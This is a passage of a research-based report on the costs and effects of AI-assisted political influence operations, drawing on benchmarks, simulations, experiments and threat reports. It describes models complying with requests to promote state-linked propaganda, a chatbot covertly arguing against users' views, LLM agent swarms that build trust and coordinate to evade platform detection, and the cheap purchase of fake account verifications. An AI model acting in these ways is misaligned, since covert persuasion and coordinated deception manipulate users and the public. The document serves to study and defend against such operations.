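Human operators could rarely afford to talk to people one at a time. A typical conversation in the contest with experts lasted 14 minutes, which would cost about £33 at a canvasser's rate. A troll writer paid $3 an hour would cost 70 cents for the same time, nearly five times as much as a 15-cent comment that may reach hundreds of readers.

A model's half of the conversation costs roughly 0.3 cents at GPT-6 Luna's prices. In most cases these conversations are additional, because nobody was paying staff to hold a million private arguments. Legitimate campaigns show the same pattern. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), American campaigns are trying out AI systems that text with voters, to gather more people's views and occasionally to persuade them. Some displacement is possible at firms that already sell text conversations, where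 Hackenburg and colleagues expect that campaigns could replace professional persuaders with models.

People still have to agree to talk to a chatbot before it can persuade them. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) spent $199.74 on advertising with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, and got 55 conversations, counting anyone who typed at least one statement. Each conversation cost $3.63 in advertising and about 5 cents in computing.

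At that price, recruiting a million people would cost $3.6 million. Paying troll writers $3 an hour to write the conversations would add $700,000. Using a model instead would add about $3,000, which would cut the total by only 16%. If the operation had to hire fluent speakers at $16 an hour, the model would cut the total by about half. An operator can avoid paying for advertising by replying to people who are already arguing online, but then needs accounts that the platform has not removed.

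### Tests of a campaign's other steps

An operator can't use a persuasive model that refuses the task. Most of the models in *InfoOps Bench* complied with requests to promote claims from state-linked sources. The benchmark's control tests on harmless political facts, such as Paris hosting the 2024 Olympics, help explain why some did not.

Claude Haiku 4.5 promoted the fewest state-linked claims, but it also wrote a straightforward post for only 70% of the harmless facts. Its low score is partly due to a general tendency to avoid writing political posts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna wrote 96% of the harmless posts and promoted 49% of the state-linked claims. DeepSeek V4 Flash also wrote 96% of the harmless posts, but only 18% of posts about well-documented facts that embarrass China, such as the violent suppression of the Tiananmen Square protests. A low score can therefore reflect caution or censorship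 as well as a judgement about harm.

A model can also comply and still be of little use. GPT-5.6 Sol produced a post every time, but in 35% of cases it removed most of what made the claim harmful. The benchmark covers only single posts written in English, and doesn't measure how persuasive they are or whether anyone would see them.

IO Factory simulates the rest of the campaign. Olejnik and colleagues filled an artificial social network with 10,000 "civilians" and 1,000 operators, all played by language models. A manager program guided the operators. The campaign went through all ten phases, from studying the audience to assessing the results. Posts could affect only the civilians they reached.

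The researchers ran each campaign 13 times and paired every run with one that had the same civilians but no operators. They measured the campaign's effect on a scale from 0 to 10:

Effect = (change with operators) − (change without operators)

They reversed the sign when the campaign aimed to lower a score. For example, if trust in public institutions fell by 0.5 with the operators present and by 0.1 without them, the campaign's effect would be 0.4.

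The actual effects were 0.13 for trust in Russia, 0.13 for support for eating insects and 0.34 for distrust of public institutions. These are small shifts for a campaign that controlled one account in eleven and reached about half of the civilians. But their size depends on the simulator's rules, under which a language model judged how persuasive each post was and a formula chosen by the researchers turned that judgement into a change of opinion. Olejnik and colleagues state that the results do not estimate real-world persuasion.

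In the simulation, the campaign against public institutions did best more because of how civilians responded to its posts than because of how many they saw. Its civilians had about 20% more recorded encounters with relevant posts than those in the other campaign, but 90% of the encounters changed a civilian's score, compared with about 30% in the other campaign.

The simulation shows that models can carry out the steps of a campaign together, and a larger run with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 operators also worked. The simulation can't show what AI adds to an influence operation, because the comparison runs had no operators. A fairer comparison would use operators who paste the same text everywhere, as many real ones did. The simulated operators also got their accounts for free, which removes one of the main costs of a real campaign.

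### Forced reading and ordinary use

A weakness of all the persuasion experiments above is that participants were paid to read an article or hold a conversation, while most people scroll past political posts from strangers. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a video advertisement's effect in a survey would remain if the video ran on YouTube as an advertisement that viewers cannot skip. The median answer was 14%, and the answers ranged from 1% to 60%.

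Chen and colleagues estimated that chatbots might persuade voters more cheaply than advertising, at $48 to $74 per persuaded voter compared with $100. That result depends on reducing the advertisement's effect to 1% of its survey value, the lowest answer any expert gave, while leaving the chatbot's at 100%. At the experts' median answer of 14%, the advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. Reducing the chatbot's effect to 14% as well would raise its cost to between $340 and $530. Chen and colleagues were open about these assumptions and warned that chatbots would be hard to scale up. Of 8,253 people who saw an advertisement offering $1 for a conversation, only 73 typed two or more statements.

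The best evidence on ordinary use comes from Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income (regular government payments to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used a normal chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

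Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers vary. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. If the policy had been on a ballot, the hidden persuasion would have shifted about 1% of votes and the open conversation 21%.

Lack of exposure explains only part of the difference. The chatbot mentioned basic income in 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. When Velez and colleagues adjusted for this, the estimated effect on people who saw the argument was 0.068, twice the overall figure but less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark is also a weaker argument. The sentences about basic income came to 54 words in a typical hidden attempt, compared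 with 212 in the open conversation. Some of the effect may also have worn off before the final survey.

The experiment probably overstates what a chatbot company could do in some ways and understates it in others. The researchers paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week and chose an issue on which few Americans have firm views. But they also told the chatbot to be restrained, and it could raise the issue only when a conversation gave it an opening. A troll account can go straight to a discussion of its target subject. Users still rated the persuasive chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it, so restraint did not keep the attempt hidden.

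The objection about forced reading applies equally to both texts in a comparison. Participants were paid to read the Russian and Iranian articles as well as GPT-3's. The real effects of both may be far smaller than 19 or 23 points, but nothing suggests that casual readers would read the human-written articles more closely. The objection therefore undermines predictions of large effects on voters, but not the finding that models write well enough for propaganda.

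Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there is no evidence of AI persuasion outside experiments, although every political campaign and intelligence agency can use the technology. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also expects real influence to be harder than persuasion in a study. But modest effects are hard to detect, which makes the lack of evidence less informative. Even with random assignment and 2,566 completed surveys, Velez and colleagues only just detected an effect of 0.034. A covert campaign has no control group, so an effect of that size would almost certainly go unnoticed.

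## Budgets, account prices and staffing of influence operations

In the persuasion experiments, the researchers supplied the readers. A real operation has to find its own, and a case in OpenAI's February 2026 report shows how much this matters. A ChatGPT user linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, asked for seven tweets in a single prompt. OpenAI, which calls this campaign Fish Food, found six of them on six different X accounts. The most-viewed tweet had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least-viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers.

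OpenAI concludes that follower counts probably explain the difference in views better than the use of AI does. Six tweets are a small sample, and their wording differed. Follower counts don't explain all of it, since the large account got about one view for every four followers and the small one about one for every 15. But the same model wrote all the tweets at once, so the quality of the writing is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 2,600 to 1.

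At the Internet Research Agency's pace of five or six tweets an hour, the seven tweets would have taken a writer paid $3 an hour about 80 minutes and cost $4. An audience of 600,000 followers is worth far more than that. OpenAI could not establish how the tweets reached the six accounts, so it is unclear whether Rybar owned the accounts, paid their owners or gave the text away.

### Known budgets and staffing

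The Fish Food user also asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services that Rybar could sell. The list included running X and Telegram accounts, an "investigative journalism" website about Africa, paid articles in French-language media, and a network of accounts to amplify them. Another prompt concerned a proposal for what looked like an election interference team in Africa, which would recruit local agents and organise large events. The most ambitious plan had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. That is an asking price, and OpenAI found no activity in Africa that matched the proposals.

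Most items on Rybar's list are ways of reaching people. A model can write the website's articles and the posts, but it can't hire a hall, and the operation still has to pay for newspaper space even if a model writes the text.

China's "cyber special operations" had far more staff. One province had 300 operators, according to a report that the user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to edit, and other reports mentioned similar teams elsewhere. The teams used AI for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing, and had experimented with the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 on their own computers.

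One report counted more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Writing them at 20 short comments an hour would take 2,500 hours. If the unit was the same 300-person team, that is little more than one day's work for each operator, or about four days at five posts an hour. The user also described millions of posts on Chinese networks. At 20 an hour, each million would take 25 people a year.

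The staff evidently did many other things. They filed thousands of abuse reports against one dissident's replies on X, created accounts that impersonated other dissidents, and in one case posed as American immigration officials. Plain-clothes officers put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives and then circulated photographs of the posters. Much of this work needs people, and some needs police powers.

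The operators had plenty of staff and free models but still lacked an audience. Fewer than 150 of the 50,000 posts received more than 300 shares or comments. When the teams targeted the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister, platforms removed almost 200 of their accounts within days, by the user's count. OpenAI found YouTube videos from the campaign with four views or fewer.

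Leaked papers about GoLaxy, a Beijing company that uses AI for propaganda, describe a more ambitious use of AI. Vanderbilt University published them in Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson's archive, *The GoLaxy Documents*. According to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, the 399 pages describe fake people whom the company tailors to individual targets, and files on 2,000 American public figures. The Chinese Academy of Sciences founded GoLaxy, which had nearly 1,000 employees, and the documents claim ties to military and civilian intelligence.

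A headcount of 1,000 suggests that AI personas still need staff, but it does not show how many employees work on them, since most may be collecting and analysing social media data. The documents are also the company's own description of its abilities, and GoLaxy has denied the claims about its work. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* reports that GoLaxy built personas with tools including DeepSeek's reasoning model, and allegedly used personas before Taiwan's January 2024 election. DeepSeek released its first reasoning model after that election, so any personas active at the time must have relied on other tools.

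### What cheaper writing saves

None of these sources gives the share of a budget spent on writing, so the example below uses assumed figures. If writing takes a share *s* of the budget and AI cuts its cost by a fraction *c*, total spending falls by a fraction *s* × *c*. If Rybar's $600,000 project spent 15% ($90,000) on writing and AI cut that by 70%, the project would save $63,000, or 10.5% of its budget, and at most 15% if writing became free.

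A group that mainly posts comments saves much more, because most of its budget is writers' wages, but the saving depends on how the writers spend their time. Writers at Cyber Front Z, the Russian troll farm in Musser's cost model, had a quota of 200 comments a shift, and presumably had to find the posts and log in to accounts as well as write. If finding posts and logging in take half the shift, a model can speed up only the other half.

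| Assumed operation | Share spent on writing | Fall in total cost | Saving on $600,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed campaign with agents and paid articles | 15% | 10.5% | $63,000 |
| Comment farm, half of writers' time spent on posting | 40% | 28% | $168,000 |
| Comment farm, all of writers' time spent on writing | 80% | 56% | $336,000 |

The operator can spend the savings on a bigger campaign. If every part grows in proportion, the mixed campaign becomes 12% larger for the same money, while the comment farm in the last row becomes 2.3 times as large. The forecast of much cheaper disinformation therefore holds for operations that sell comments by the thousand, which have also had the least visible effect.

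The mixed campaign could instead spend its savings on more text. At 15 cents a comment, $90,000 buys 600,000 comments, and after the 70% price cut it buys two million. Whether the extra comments help depends on what it costs to post them and whether anyone reads them.

### The price of an account

Posting an influence operation's messages is cheap. Most platforms ask a new user to enter a code sent by text message, and vendors with farms of SIM cards sell these verifications in bulk. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science*, introduced an index that tracks the daily price of a verification in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms.

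The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) gives the average price of verifying an account in the year to July 2025. The price was $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers have to show photo ID, but $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia. By platform, the global average was $0.10 for X and Instagram, $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp.

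Trolling Stone, the campaign defending an alleged cult leader in Argentina, required each fake account to post 20 times a day. At that rate, 274 accounts could post two million comments in a year. Verifying them would cost $71 at the American price. If platforms removed every account after a week, the operator would need more than 14,000 accounts a year. With one large vendor, only 21% of the researchers' attempts to verify American Facebook accounts worked. If the operator also had to pay for failed attempts at that rate, verifying a year's supply would cost about $18,000, or 3% of Rybar's budget. Proxies, phones and the staff time to set up the accounts would add to this.

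The distribution argument should distinguish between cheap accounts without followers and more expensive accounts that have them. The index does not include prices for real audiences. One of No Bell's Facebook Pages, Kenya Watchtower, was previously called Farmtown5, which suggests that the Russian operators bought it from a supplier instead of building a following themselves.

Fake engagement is cheap too. A 2022 study by one of the index's creators found that about ten euros bought 90,000 fake views or 200 fake comments on a typical post. That is roughly 5 cents a comment, including the account and the posting. In Musser's example, the writing alone costs 15 cents. Vendors were therefore already selling comments for less than it would cost to write each one individually, probably before ChatGPT was released. Many of the comments were presumably copies or a few stock words, so there was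 little writing for a model to displace at the bottom of the market.

The index also provides some evidence of political demand. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price of verification rose an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp. The researchers found no such link on Facebook or Instagram. Telegram and WhatsApp accounts can reveal a phone number's country, so an operator needs local numbers. On Facebook, most readers wouldn't notice that an account posting about an American election was registered in Russia. The price rises are consistent with a surge in demand from influence operations, but scammers and ordinary campaigns may also want more accounts before an election. A 15% rise adds only about $150 to the price of 1,000 WhatsApp accounts.

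### Whether paid trolls have lost work

The most direct evidence on paid posting comes from interviews that Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) conducted with 72 people in Taiwan and India around the two countries' 2024 elections. Their paper, *Generative Propaganda*, is a different work from the DCWeekly study of the same name. In Taiwan they interviewed fact-checkers, officials and others who track propaganda. In India they also interviewed people who make political content, including influencers, consultants and advertisers.

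Operators in India kept paying people to post, because such labour was cheap there, and used AI to vary the wording. A social media influencer who worked in political communications said that fact-checkers notice when many accounts post similar captions, and that ChatGPT would vary them more than a person would. The people who post therefore kept their work, but anyone who had been paid to write the captions may have lost some. Where operators had previously pasted the same caption everywhere, AI replaced only the copying and not any paid writing.

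This evidence is limited. The interviews ended in June 2024, Daepp and colleagues did not count jobs, and in Taiwan they did not speak to any operators. Nobody appears to have published a troll farm's headcount from before and after it adopted generative AI. The reports from China show hundreds of operators working alongside AI in 2025, but not whether there would have been more without it.

AI also created work for some people. Ritwick Shrivastav, a political consultant from northern India, hired local staff in a region whose language he did not speak. They used ChatGPT on their phones to translate messages into English for him. The English was broken but good enough, and he felt he could work anywhere in India. The arrangement may have taken work from a translator.

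The Indian creators with reputations to protect avoided deceptive content or made their use of AI obvious. One consultant made a candidate's image deliberately cartoonish, and the founder of an AI company put a visible watermark on his work after a scandal over a faked video of an actress. Anonymous troll groups and foreign operators had little reason to take such care. These examples are mostly pictures and video, but the fear of lawsuits and lost clients would apply to text too.

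### The dispute over distribution

Simon, Altay and Mercier argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that extra false content changes little, because demand limits how much of it people consume. Most people see very little misinformation, and a small group of committed users, who can already find plenty, consume most of it. Supplying more doesn't increase the attention people have to give. Better writing could also help honest outlets. The three researchers calculate that, because reliable news is so much more common, AI would have to raise the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news before misinformation gained overall.

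Kapoor and Narayanan made the distribution argument that year in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. In their summary of it, *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?*, they write that AI reduces bad actors' costs but gives them no new capabilities. They later tested their view in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), using *WIRED* magazine's database of AI use in that year's elections. Half of the 78 cases involved no intent to deceive. For each of the other 39, they estimated that making similar content without AI would have cost at most a few hundred dollars.

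A few hundred dollars is cheap for one faked recording, but a campaign that wants 1,000 versions would have to pay that sum many times. The database also consists of cases that people recognised as AI, so it favours striking pictures and voices over ordinary-looking comments. It is good evidence that spectacular AI fakes did not decide elections, but weaker evidence about text.

Later reviews mostly support the sceptics. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, conclude that traditional sources of influence mattered more than AI in the 2024 elections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds limited systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread or more effective than human-made content. It adds that distribution often costs more than generating the text.

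Daepp and colleagues object that distribution does not stop a well-funded campaign, because political parties can hire influencers, pay content farms to post, or message voters on encrypted apps. Their interviewees described an extensive grey market for these services. But a party that hires influencers is still paying for distribution, so the cost remains even if rich campaigns can afford it. The grey market also has problems. One woman hired an operation to comment on her behalf, then discovered that the same accounts had earlier posted for the party she opposed.

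A more serious challenge is that AI might make distribution itself cheaper. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes groups of AI agents that keep their identities and memories, coordinate towards a shared goal, and adapt to how people respond, with little human oversight. Such agents could map a community, learn its slang, join its discussions for months and gain followers before saying anything political. They could also test many versions of a message and make a minority view look common by agreeing with one another from accounts that seem unconnected.

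On Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of the Internet Research Agency's content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Sceptics cite this as a reason to doubt that social media propaganda changes much. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues think these results partly reflect the limits of human staff, who cost money, work slowly and can test only a few messages. If so, the 2016 results are a poor guide to what AI agents could do.

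Suppose the mixed campaign also spends 35% of its budget on people who run accounts and build relationships, and AI agents cut that cost by 70% too. The campaign's total cost then falls by 35%, or $210,000, instead of 10.5%. The other half of the budget, which pays for local agents, events and paid articles, stays the same.

In a 2023 footnote, Simon, Altay and Mercier raised a similar possibility, that chatbots could form relationships with many people and then feed them misinformation, but set it aside as entirely speculative. It is less speculative now. OpenAI describes a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, in which a chatbot posed as a flirtatious receptionist. Staff using ChatGPT then took over, and a "mentor" persuaded the victims to pay. The scammers automated some of the trust-building but kept people for the stage that brought in the money. They also paid for social media advertisements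 to find their targets, so the case also supports the distribution argument.

Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues find no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are conducting influence operations at scale (*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, 2026). They expect to see mixed teams first, with people providing accounts, judgement and local knowledge while models produce text in volume and translate. They also point out that the low cost of generating text with small local models does not show what a complete campaign would cost.

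Parts of a swarm exist. The University of Cambridge mentions a network of 1,140 X accounts that used generative AI to hold automated conversations. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025) describes a simulation in which agents coordinated almost as well when they merely knew who shared their goals as when they discussed and voted on a plan. But neither example shows that such accounts can win a real following. It would be useful to compare what agents and human staff cost per genuine follower gained, but no such figures seem to exist.

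For now, the distribution argument fits the disclosed campaigns better. New accounts with machine-written posts mostly stayed small, while the same kind of text did well on accounts that already had followers. But those operators mainly used models as writing tools, so their failures are weak evidence about agents that spend months building an audience. Agents would also compete with each other. If 50 operations each send agents posing as friendly strangers into the same forum, its members may stop trusting newcomers, making trust harder for everyone to gain.

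### Who gains most

Cheaper writing helps small operators more than the percentage saving suggests. Rybar can pay 15 writers, so a model saves it some money. An activist with $1,000 and no staff could not have run a campaign of 50,000 comments, because writing them by hand would cost $7,500. With a model, the campaign would cost about $2,250 if a person checked the output and almost nothing otherwise. All of the activist's comments would add to the total volume, since none would replace comments written by hand.

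Firms for hire gain too, at least at first. Shawn Eib, who leads investigations at the disinformation-detection company Alethea, told Axios that AI has lowered the cost of entry enough for many more firms to offer such services. Competition may then force firms to pass their savings on to clients. A client who wants Rybar's mixed campaign would save at most $63,000, with the price falling from $600,000 to $537,000. That saving probably matters less to the client than having more suppliers to choose from.

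How much AI helps operations in other languages depends on how well models write those languages. In Taiwan, investigators used to spot mainland Chinese operations by mistakes in converting simplified characters to traditional ones, and AI now helps operators avoid such mistakes. Ethan Tu, the founder of Taiwan AI Labs, saw suspicious accounts join arguments on a Taiwanese forum and, at the same time, English-language arguments in the United States. The greatest gains are probably in languages that models write well but few foreign operators speak.

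Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues report that models perform much worse in many African languages than in English, which makes convincing fake local personas harder to create. Moderation and fact-checking software is also weaker in these languages, so a clumsy campaign may still escape detection. Operators can also write in French or English, mix languages, or hire local people to correct the text.

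Limited internet access restricts an online campaign's direct reach. About 36% of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide. But the people online include many journalists, officials and religious leaders, whose views reach others through radio and conversation. An operation that convinces a radio host reaches the host's listeners without paying for it, and they never see the accounts that might have made them suspicious. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues think the most immediate danger in conflict-affected African states may come from domestic governments and their challengers, who already have local networks.

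### Defences

If demand and distribution are what limit influence operations, tools aimed at AI text will achieve little. Kapoor and Narayanan reject watermarking, provenance labels and AI detection as answers to disinformation and prefer strengthening existing defences such as fact-checking. Simon, Altay and Mercier would support journalists, fact-checkers and trust in reliable news. They accept that their evidence comes mostly from wealthy democracies, where those institutions are comparatively strong. Judging by Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues' account, such institutions may be much weaker in Mali or Ethiopia.

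The Cambridge researchers propose regulating SIM cards to raise the price of accounts. Britain passed a law against SIM farms in April 2025. After Russia banned registration by third parties, vendors stopped selling verifications for Russian numbers, although vendors in Russia kept selling foreign ones. Raising the American price to Japan's level would increase the cost of 1,000 accounts from $260 to $4,930. That would deter an activist with $1,000 but hardly affect a $600,000 campaign, unless platforms removed accounts so quickly that the campaign needed tens of thousands. A national rule also works less well for Facebook than for WhatsApp and Telegram, because an operator on Facebook can use numbers from a cheaper country.

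Schroeder, Cha and colleagues want platforms to look for coordination between accounts instead of judging individual posts, and outsiders to audit the results. They also propose ways to prove that an account belongs to a person, small subscription fees, and an international observatory that would pool evidence about campaigns. To make manipulation less profitable, platforms could discount fake engagement and withhold advertising revenue from it. Proof of identity is risky because some people have no documents and dissidents may need anonymity, so Schroeder, Cha and colleagues suggest letting verified people post anonymously. AI agents might learn to imitate the irregular timing of real grassroots movements, so these measures would mainly make an operation more expensive and easier to discover.

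Even a tiny fee can reduce misuse by identifying the customer. Indian fact-checkers told Daepp and colleagues that they saw less misuse of ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning service, after it began charging $1 a month, because payment linked users to real accounts. Daepp and colleagues also recommend showing an account's past behaviour, including whether it has spread deceptive content. A content farm can now delete its old posts, change its name and sell its followers to a new client. A lasting record would lower the value of those followers, the part of an operation that AI has not yet made cheap.
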